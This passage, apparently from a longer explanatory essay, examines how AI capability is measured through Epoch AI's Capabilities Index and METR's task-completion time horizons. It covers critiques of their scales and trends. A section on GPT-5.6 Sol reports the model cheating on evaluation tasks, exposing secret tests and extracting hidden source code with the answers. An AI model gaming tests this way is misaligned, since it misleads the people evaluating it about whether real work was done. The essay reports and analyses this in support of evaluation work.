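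The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to infer people's ability and the difficulty of test questions on one scale. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, every question has the same slope. The mathematics is almost identical to Elo ratings in chess, with a question in place of the opponent. Ho and colleagues differ from psychologists mainly in using a model's average over a whole benchmark instead of its answer to each question, because many benchmarks don't come with question-level results. MMLU therefore counts as one item although it has about 16,000 questions. Splitting it into two benchmarks of similar difficulty would double its weight in the fit without adding any data.

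### The arbitrary zero and unit

Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope doesn't change the predictions either. The data therefore can't determine where zero lies or how large a unit is.

Ho and colleagues set the scale's zero point and unit by giving WinoGrande, a 2019 test of working out what a pronoun refers to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI instead fixes the scores of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as a thermometer is set by the freezing and boiling points of water. In the paper's table, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, has 2.65, so one unit in the paper is roughly 24 points on the index. GPT-5's score is 15 per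 cent higher than Claude's on the index but 46 per cent higher in the paper, and neither percentage measures how much more capable GPT-5 is, because both depend on where the scale's zero is placed.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on the index, at 167. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models have improved by 6 points a year.

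Small differences between models may be noise. For example, o1-mini scores 136.6 on the index, with a 90 per cent interval from 133.0 to 138.0. Epoch AI recalculates all the scores when new results arrive, so a model's score can change without the model being retested. The institute also says it may revise the two anchors. A forecasting question about the index should therefore specify which edition counts. The index can't show when machines will reach human level, because it has no maximum score and the official version has no human score.

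### Evidence for a common factor

Epoch AI compared how more than a dozen benchmarks rank models, to see whether models that do better on one benchmark usually do better on others. It found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

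Some of this agreement comes from comparing models of very different ages. Among children aged four to sixteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Similarly, a 2019 model will score below a 2025 model on almost any test, whether models improved through one general ability or many separate ones. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own figures and says that benchmarks covering only recent models might disagree more. Human intelligence tests mostly avoid the problem by scoring people against others of their own age.

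Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to find the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for as much of the variation among models as possible. The first sum captures about half the variation. Its weights are all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so it appears to reflect general capability. The second sum has positive weights for computer use and office work, and negative weights for vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest are all from OpenAI. This second sum is only borderline statistically significant, and the remaining ones look like noise. The analysis also fills in missing scores using those of similar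 models, which may make the data look more regular than they are.

The fitted index shows the same specialisation. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its capability predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, a test of identifying where a picture was taken, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Still, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues found that one number for each model, together with each benchmark's difficulty and slope, accounted for 81 per cent of the variation on average. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general value of 155 and a mathematics value of 160 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general value of 160.

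The Claudiness essay describes two worlds that would both produce these results. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

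A forecaster needs to know which world this is to predict how models will do at tasks nobody has trained them for. In the deep world, a rise in the index means they will improve at those tasks too, while in the contingent world they will improve only if somebody pays for it. One could test this by checking whether models' scores on an unusual benchmark follow the index. However, people outside the AI companies don't know what models saw in training, so they can't tell which benchmarks are unusual. Benchmarks that the best models fail also attract more attention than ones where they do as expected, which biases the examples people hear about.

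Factor analyses of language models have found different numbers of abilities. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023. Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found a single general one. The blog attributes such conflicts partly to tests that don't cover enough of the relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble a broad enough set of tests for people, and the right set for machines may be different. The two findings may also be compatible, because correlated factors can share a general factor, as in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory.

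### The general factor in people and in models

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability, g, explains this. Later studies confirmed the observation across many tests and cultures. One component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's scores, which is similar to the half that Epoch AI found for AI models' scores.

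This resemblance doesn't show that people or models have a single general ability. Godfrey Thomson, another psychologist, showed in 1916, in reply to Spearman, that tests can correlate without one. If there are 100 small, unrelated abilities and each test draws on 50 of them at random, any two tests will share about 25, and their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5 even though there is no general ability. Benchmarks could correlate for the same reason, since a mathematics test and a coding test both require a model to read instructions and keep track of several steps.

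Human g is better supported by evidence than the index. IQ predicts achievements outside the test, including school results and job performance. Ho and colleagues compared their capability values with users' impressions of which models are better and with the length of software tasks that models can complete. The values agreed with both, but the second comparison relies on another set of tests, and neither shows that the index predicts what models achieve in ordinary work.

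The general factor also depends on who takes the tests. Most people get nearly every abstract puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 right and do little better than guess on graduate-level science questions. Many AI models have shown the opposite pattern. A single scale of ability and difficulty can't fit both patterns, because the puzzles would have to be easier than the science questions for people and harder for these models.

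An extension of the index from the end of August 2026 deals with this by giving every test-taker four abilities. It also treats nine levels of human performance, from the average person to committees of experts, as test-takers. Benchmarks draw on the four abilities in different proportions, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The fitted abilities look like fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, the ability to carry out long tasks, and skill at older question-answering tests. This version predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a version with one ability.

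A few days before GPT-6 Astra came out, models had already passed every human level in scientific knowledge and reasoning. In long tasks the best models were reaching the level of a skilled generalist, and in fluid intelligence they were probably above the average person but still below experts. Nobody had run the older question-answering tests on recent models, which was the only reason people appeared to lead on them.

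The evidence that there are four abilities is weaker than the evidence that one is not enough. Only 6 per cent of the possible scores existed. Repeated fits produced different sets of abilities until the extension's designers assumed that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and that new releases in a model family usually improve on earlier ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human levels differently. The human comparison is good evidence that one number can't place machines relative to people, though a single number can still rank machines against each other.

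### Generality without an underlying intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators should stop looking for an underlying intelligence that explains benchmark scores. They separate three assumptions that people often make together. *Generality* means that a system should do well across many tasks, which they define as average performance over tasks drawn from some environment. *Stability* means that one fixed set of tasks will keep representing what matters. *Realism* means that a hidden property of the system produces its performance on every task. They accept generality and reject the other two as unnecessary.

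They illustrate this with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot for all three sports and succeeds. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and her robot fails at polo. The third looks for an "athletic intelligence" that will produce skill in every sport, and finds that no such quantity can meet the sports' conflicting demands. The example is weak evidence against realism, because they assume that a general skill can't meet those demands, and the first engineer's robot has to meet them too.

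Their logical point holds even without the robots. Forecasters can average a model's scores without believing in machine intelligence, just as officials can add up a decathlete's points without believing in athletic intelligence. The working definition of general capability likewise doesn't require belief in machine intelligence.

An average score indicates how a system will do on untested tasks only if the tested tasks represent them. Pollsters can predict an election without finding a hidden cause of everyone's vote, because they ask a random sample of voters. Dhar and colleagues rely on a similar principle when they extend a result from learning theory. They conclude that evaluating a system on n tasks narrows the margin of error for unseen tasks by a factor of about √n, so a hundred tasks would narrow it about tenfold. This holds only if the unseen tasks come from the same source as the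 tested ones, and nobody chooses benchmarks at random from all the work people do. Ho and colleagues think their own collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

Dhar and colleagues add evidence that rankings agree less outside such collections. The models that do best on the ARC-AGI grid puzzles often differ from those that do best on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI excludes ratings based on such votes from the index because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1. The index therefore predicts how a model will do on another typical benchmark better than it predicts whether people will like the model's answers or whether the model can do an unfamiliar job.

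### Lewis's objection to the size of the steps

Gregory Lewis makes the strongest criticism of the index in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (August 2026). He accepts that the index ranks models reasonably well, but argues that equal steps on it may not be equal amounts of capability, so nobody can use it to say how fast AI is improving. He compares the index to IQ. Traditional IQ tests rank people and then fit the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 because psychologists built the scale that way.

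In the index, the logistic curve serves the same purpose as the bell curve. Ho and colleagues also fitted a clipped linear curve, in which the score rises in a straight line from 0 to 100 per cent and is flat on either side. The next table compares the two curves on one benchmark, with the step from 27 to 50 per cent counted as 1.

| Rise in score | Capability needed, logistic curve | Capability needed, straight line |
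|---|---|---|
| 27% to 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% to 88% | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 88% to 98% | 1.9 | 0.4 |

If the logistic curve is right, a model that goes from 88 to 98 per cent has improved almost twice as much as one that goes from 27 to 50, but less than half as much if the straight line is right.

The logistic curve and the clipped line fit the data almost equally well. The logistic curve accounts for 86.4 per cent of the variation in scores and the clipped line for 86.8 per cent, but the logistic curve does slightly better on two other statistics in the same comparison. Data settled a similar choice in chess, where officials replaced the bell curve in Elo ratings with the logistic curve because weaker players won more often than the bell curve predicted. The curves for AI benchmarks differ most near 0 and 100 per cent, where Lewis thinks scores are too noisy to settle the choice.

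He considers this part of the problem fairly minor. The method combines many benchmarks, and a model near the top of one is often in the middle of a harder one, where the two curves give similar steps. The broad picture also holds if one ignores the sizes of the steps and keeps only the models' order, since Lewis finds a correlation of 0.97 between models' values on the index and their ranks.

Ranks would be a poor measure of the speed of AI progress because they ignore the size of each improvement. If a company holds back a much better model until January, the frontier moves up by one place. If it instead releases the same improvement as a hundred small upgrades by January, the frontier moves up by a hundred places. A chart of ranks would show a burst of progress in the second case, although the company ended up with the same model on the same date.

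### Benchmarks built to separate current models

Lewis's more serious point is that the index similarly depends on the people who make benchmarks. They want tests that distinguish today's best models, so they replace a saturated benchmark with one on which those models score neither near zero nor near 100 per cent. Epoch AI deliberately collects benchmarks that have not saturated. The benchmarks in the index therefore change partly in response to the models they measure.

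Suppose models begin to improve half as fast, and designers respond with benchmarks that spread smaller differences in capability over the whole range from 0 to 100 per cent. Scores on the new benchmarks could then rise as quickly as scores on the old ones did. The index can correct for this by giving the new benchmarks steeper slopes, but this requires assuming that benchmarks' curves differ only in position and steepness. On every benchmark with a slope of 1, for example, going from 27 to 50 per cent must take the same gain in capability as going from 88 to 95. Lewis doubts that this is true of tests as different as mathematics problems and office chores. If each benchmark can have a rising curve of any shape, the scores determine only the order of the models.

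He estimates that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. This fits his suspicion that the instrument has changed, and he uses it to question Epoch AI's report that progress nearly doubled in pace in 2024. But he calls the evidence far from conclusive. The new benchmarks may separate models more finely, in which case the index corrects for the difference correctly. The estimated slopes of the old benchmarks may also be too low, because most models in the data score near the top of those tests, so the data contain little information about the rest of the curve.

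The subjects of the benchmarks affect the index, as does their steepness. Many of the new benchmarks test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. If designers add several hard coding tests, a model that is especially good at coding rises on the index, partly because "general" capability now includes more coding.

Ho and colleagues ran two checks that answer some of these worries. In one, they dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the index a hundred times. The frontier's yearly gain was 0.55 units in the full data. Across the refits, the median gain was 0.54, and most values fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The trend therefore doesn't depend on a handful of benchmarks, although random removal can't reveal a bias that most of the benchmarks share.

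They also compared benchmarks whose results the leading companies publish with benchmarks that the companies don't mention. If companies trained their models for the benchmarks they publish, capabilities should look higher on those. They were higher by 0.12 units, or about two and a half months of progress at the average rate, but the difference could easily be chance. This is some evidence against widespread gaming, but it doesn't address Lewis's argument, which doesn't depend on companies training for tests.

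A unit of capability would have a clearer meaning if all benchmarks had the same slope, as in the Rasch model. Each extra unit would then multiply a model's odds of success by the same amount on every benchmark. When slopes differ, one unit multiplies the odds by 2.7 on a benchmark with a slope of 1 but by 7.4 on one with a slope of 2. Lewis suggests that researchers might be able to put together benchmarks with equal slopes, but he says the result would still measure success at answering questions. A model with twice the odds of answering mathematics questions correctly isn't necessarily twice as good at mathematics.

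### The gaps between GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5

The index shows a larger improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people found the later one less impressive. When Ho and colleagues included data from before 2023, they estimated capabilities of 1.01 for a version of GPT-3, 1.62 for GPT-4 and 2.61 for GPT-5. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is 0.99, about 1.6 times the gap of 0.61 between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

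They suggest two explanations for the mismatch. The first is that OpenAI released several notable models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including GPT-4o and o3, so users experienced that improvement in smaller steps. The second is that few benchmark results exist for the oldest models, which makes GPT-3's score unreliable. Lewis thinks neither explanation is needed, because the sizes of the gaps mostly reflect the statistical model's assumptions and aren't tied to what people find impressive.

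The next table shows how the gaps between the three models can change if only their order is meaningful. The second and third rows change the values but keep the order.

| Scale | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | First gap | Second gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability as estimated | 1.01 | 1.62 | 2.61 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Natural logarithm of capability | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| −1 divided by capability | −0.99 | −0.62 | −0.38 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

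The second gap is larger on the original scale, and the two are almost equal on the logarithmic scale. On the third scale the first gap is larger, which matches what many users felt. All three scales would fit the benchmark scores equally well if each benchmark could have its own curve. On METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task a model can complete, Lewis puts the second gap at about 30 times the first.

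The disagreement about GPT-5 can't show that either the users or the index was wrong. Users may have been thinking of how many new things they could do with each model, while the index reflects success on a changing collection of tests. The larger second gap doesn't mean that GPT-5 was the more important advance. If the shared logistic curve is a good description, it means that GPT-5 multiplied the odds of success on a typical benchmark by more than GPT-4 had.

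### Epoch AI's position

Epoch AI says that only the differences between scores on the index are meaningful. It calls the scale linear, and says that "in theory" a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and that a change in the trend's slope indicates faster or slower progress. It adds that other quantities need not be linear in the index. For example, when the index was launched, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

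Ho and colleagues are more cautious in the paper behind the index. They say it is unclear what a capability of 3 means, and that people's intuitions about models may include speed and price, which the benchmarks don't measure. They describe their single number as a deliberate simplification that they wanted to try before anything more complicated. Jean-Stanislas Denain, who co-wrote the paper, commented on a draft of Lewis's essay, though Lewis notes that such help doesn't imply agreement. A reader replied to the published essay that almost everyone who works on these measures agrees with it.

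Lewis has the stronger argument on whether equal steps on the index are equally impressive. The fitting procedure uses no information about what impresses people, and index gains and impressiveness seem to differ for the GPT models. Epoch AI's weaker claim, that differences between models are meaningful, is easier to defend as long as "meaningful" refers to benchmark performance. Lewis grants that capability is probably closer to a linear function of the index than to some absurd transformation of it, such as its 250th power, but he thinks this falls far short of what is needed to measure a rate of progress.

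### Which claims need only the order

Even a forecaster who trusts only the order of the models can conclude that GPT-6 Astra, at 167, is more capable than GPT-5, at 150, across this collection of benchmarks. Models two or three points apart are too close to rank.

A question such as "Will any model pass 180 by the end of 2027?" also remains meaningful. At 14 points a year from 167 in September 2026, the frontier would pass 180 around August 2027. This projection assumes that the trend of the past two years will continue, including that benchmark designers will keep working as they have, but it doesn't require each point to represent the same amount of capability. According to Ho and colleagues, a similar projection made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low over the following year because it would have missed the rise of reasoning models.

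Stretching the scale between levels also doesn't change the delays between developers or the computing power needed to reach a given level. If one company's model reaches a level in March that another company's model reached the previous June, the delay is nine months on any version of the scale. Ho and colleagues compared models within narrow bands of capability and found that the computing power needed to train a model in a given band fell by a median factor of about ten a year, with estimates from 2 to 400. Their main estimate, a factor of six, does depend on the spacing between levels, because it assumes that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of computing power.

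The scale doesn't support claims that compare different parts of it, such as the claim that GPT-5 was a bigger advance than GPT-4, or that a ten-point gap between two early models equals a ten-point gap between two recent ones. Asking whether AI improved faster in 2026 than in 2025 also compares different parts of the scale, because the 2026 models started from a higher level.

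## Human working time and money as units of capability

A point on the Epoch Capabilities Index means little outside the benchmarks behind it. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, instead measures capability by how long a skilled person would need to do the same task, a unit people already understand. An hour is the same length anywhere on the scale, so measuring in hours seems to provide the equal steps that the index lacks. Other researchers test AI on work that somebody would pay for, which lets them measure capability in money.

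### From timed people to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's method, which defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to finish tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It pays them to work as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. These people work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years of experience on average, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take.

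The shortest tasks are single steps of a programmer's work and take a person 1 to 30 seconds. One of the longest is to follow a 3,000-word specification and write code that processes payments from different time zones and currencies without counting any twice. *The latest AI scaling graph*, on the AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter, gives the experts' average time for this task as 23 hours 37 minutes. A task counts as long only if people can't easily split it up. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them all in an hour.

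The model then attempts each task several times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. It fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is nearly the formula behind Epoch AI's index, with log h as the model's capability and log t as the difficulty. However, METR measures difficulty by timing people, while Epoch AI infers it from models' scores.

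When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. The task length at which the chance is 80% is h × (1/4)^(1/β). The next table compares two imaginary models that both have a 50% horizon of two hours.

| Task length | Success with β = 1 | Success with β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% | 78% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 70% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 30% |
| 80% horizon | 30 minutes | 12 minutes |

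Claude Opus 4.6 resembles the second model. Its 50% horizon is about 12 hours, but its 80% horizon is only a little over an hour.

The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of a given length, and a model's chance of success differs from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace. This differs from the length of time a model can work alone, because models usually finish several times faster than people do.

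### The values and the end of the ruler

The first five values in this table come from the larger task suite that METR (2026) introduced in January. They predate a correction in March that lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent and reduced the value for Claude Opus 4.5 from 320 minutes to 293. The value for Opus 4.6 includes the correction.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
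| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 719 minutes | 5 to 66 hours |

METR's January figures give a doubling time for the horizon of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. The choice of period greatly affects a forecast, because the horizon grows nearly fourfold in a year at the 196-day rate and about seventeenfold at the 89-day rate.

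A model's measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. The doubling time since 2024 had been 109 days on the old suite. *how to game the metr plot* points out that the leading models in 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR's data contained only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could have raised its model's horizon by training on similar work, perhaps without meaning to.

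The suite has too few long tasks that the best models fail. It has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had human times for only five of them, and none is longer than 30 hours. That is why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

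That interval allows for a different selection of tasks but not for errors in the human times. In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that 80 per cent of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates, since an unusually slow attempt can put a task at the top of the list. METR roughly estimates that correcting for this would lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30 per cent, but it can't rule out anything from no change to a 60 per cent reduction. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published would cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, though Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

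### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness (METR, 2026). Cheating here means exploiting a fault in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The model's time horizon depends on how METR treats these attempts.

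| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The model did the same things in every row, yet the highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

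METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, is the most sensible one for forecasting useful work, because code that only fools the tests is not what a customer paid for. The rule may still understate what a model can do, since a model that cheated might have been able to complete the task honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids this problem only if the discarded tasks resemble the others, and here it left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can change how often a model cheats. A forecasting question about time horizons therefore needs to specify the scoring rule and the instructions as well as the number of hours.

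### Test hours and office hours

METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, which often isn't true of office work. Lee notes that people may disagree about what needs doing and about whether someone did it well. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that none of the tasks involves other agents and that few penalize mistakes. He also thinks METR timed too few people and chose them from too narrow a group. METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and reports that models do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

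OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports estimated success rates for the company's agents on its internal research tasks. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. In October, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

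METR's curve can be roughly fitted to these figures by treating every task in a band as if it had the band's middle length. The 50% horizon is then about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. These values are far below METR's, but they double about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon barely moves, from about 13 minutes to 16, because the curve became flatter. This second result is shaky, since it extends the curve well below the shortest tasks in the data. Naam reaches a similar conclusion about the 80% level in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than projections of METR's chart imply, and argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening.

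Part of the gap may arise because METR and OpenAI count different people's hours. On some tasks from the maintenance of METR's own code, its staff were about ten times as fast as contractors because they knew the code. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, a two-hour task in its data could take twenty hours for the outsiders whom METR times. The two sets of figures would then be much closer than they appear. Naam is still right that nobody should read METR's hours as hours of an experienced employee's working day.

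METR has since changed its tests. Its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 relied on five difficult tasks (METR, 2026). Two months later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave a wider update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one of these, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. When success depends on somebody's opinion, scores are less certain, even if the human times are exact.

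### Whether an hour is a natural unit

As a measure of labour, time has a true zero and equal steps. But forecasters want to measure a model's capability, and a model that can do tasks twice as long may not be twice as capable. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the exponential growth of time horizons may be a fact about people doing tasks, and only indirectly about AI.

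He suggests that the time a person needs grows exponentially with the difficulty of the task. If each step of difficulty makes a task take four times as long, tasks at successive steps take a skilled person 4 minutes, 16 minutes, about an hour, about four hours, and about 17 hours. A model that advances one step a year improves at a steady rate, but its time horizon quadruples every year.

Studies of how long people take to answer test questions give this idea some support. Completion times usually follow a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve, and a more able person takes a roughly constant fraction of a less able person's time. Lewis notes that he can recall the answer to a multiplication that a child has to work out, but would need weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics could answer far sooner. Few people would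 say that the abilities differ by several orders of magnitude, as the times do.

A task's length therefore depends on who is timed. If the people METR hired had taken twice as long on every task, every horizon in the table above would be twice as long. The doubling time would stay the same, so the trend is more trustworthy than any particular number of hours. In some cases the length isn't defined at all, as when Lewis asks how long an average physicist in 1915 would have needed to discover general relativity.

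He also shows that if an hour is a unit of capability, the upgrade from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released about three months later, has a horizon of 719. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than the 293 minutes between Opus 4.5 and no ability at all.

The interval for Opus 4.6 starts at five hours, so the step to that model might be close to nothing. On the 80% horizon, the step is only 40 per cent as large as all earlier progress. But the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, which are better measured, also exceeds all progress before it. Any quantity that keeps doubling will gain more in slightly over one doubling time than in all the time before. Anyone who finds this conclusion absurd has to reject the idea that capability is proportional to the horizon.

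There is a reasonable case for measuring capability in human working time. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a system that can take over twice as much of it is arguably twice as useful. Our sense that progress has been steadier may be unreliable, since, as Lewis concedes, our eyes and ears also respond roughly to the logarithm of brightness and loudness. Time also puts otherwise unrelated tests on a common scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that METR could put GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on one chart, although no single benchmark suits both.

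The argument from wages is weaker than it looks, because a system with an eight-hour horizon can already do any number of eight-hour tasks side by side. Raising its horizon to 16 hours adds only the tasks between those lengths, so the usefulness of the longer horizon depends on how much of that work exists. Suppose a firm spends 60 per cent of its working hours on tasks shorter than eight hours and 20 per cent on tasks of eight to 16 hours. If the system completes every task within its horizon and none beyond it, doubling the horizon raises the share of the work it can do from 60 to 80 per cent, an increase of a third.

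An hour is therefore a good unit of human labour, but there is no particular reason to treat it as the natural unit of capability. Forecasters can still use it, because whether a model can do month-long tasks half the time is a clear question however hours relate to capability, provided somebody can build and time the tasks. They also have an empirical reason to draw the trend in time horizons as a straight line on a logarithmic chart. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that exponential growth fitted these horizons much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve.

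### The same progress on two axes

On a chart with a linear scale, METR's time horizons curve steeply upwards while Epoch AI's index rises in a roughly straight line. People who see only one of the charts can get opposite impressions of where AI is heading. Lewis argues that the two show essentially the same trend, because the logarithm of the horizon correlates well with the index. Epoch AI's figure at launch was five index points per doubling of the horizon. At that rate, the index's recent rise of 14 points a year implies a doubling every 130 days. METR's own figure is 131 days since 2023, but 89 days since 2024.

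The horizon also nearly restates the plain score. Because METR gives its models nearly the same set of tasks, the percentage of tasks that a model completes almost determines its place on the fitted curve. Lewis finds that each additional six percentage points correspond to about one doubling of the horizon. *how to game the metr plot* similarly argues that the horizon may add little information to the benchmark score. The human times do add some information, though, because models in METR's data fail more often at tasks that take people longer, which the mathematics does not guarantee.

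Both measures sped up in 2024. Many people took this as confirmation that the new reasoning models had changed the pace of progress, since two organisations had found it with different methods. Lewis proposes that a change in the tests could have produced the acceleration in both cases. In the index, the change is the shift towards steeper benchmarks and reasoning tests described in the last section. In METR's data, the change comes where the collection of short tasks joins the collection of long ones.

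The short tasks are single actions, while a longer task is more like a chain of actions that must all succeed. Suppose a model's chance of getting each action right rises from 90 to 95 per cent. Its score on single actions rises by five points, but its chance of completing a task that needs ten actions in a row rises from 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰) to 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰). A steady improvement would therefore raise scores slowly while models are working through the short tasks and quickly once they reach the long ones. METR's scores do start to climb faster at about 25 per cent, roughly where the short tasks end.

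An odd result in METR's post on modelling assumptions fits this explanation. When METR counted every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and without them it fell more steeply and crossed 50% earlier. If short and long tasks separate models to different degrees, as Lewis suspects, one curve can't describe both.

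Lewis's proposal is plausible but unproven. Reasoning models also arrived in 2024, and a real jump in ability would have bent both lines in the same way. The original paper's trend for the longer tasks alone is steeper than its overall trend, as his account predicts. METR's old and new suites both show the acceleration, which counts against his account, though each contains the same join. A cleaner test would give one evenly spaced set of long tasks to models from before and after 2024, but the older models would fail nearly all of them. Lewis has shown that the two measures could share a distortion, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it first appeared.

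The same caution applies to a more recent claim. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR measured this on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, so the comparison assumes that every point on the index represents the same amount of improvement. METR also had other evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check how far that evidence makes up for the scale's weakness.

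### Tests made of paid work

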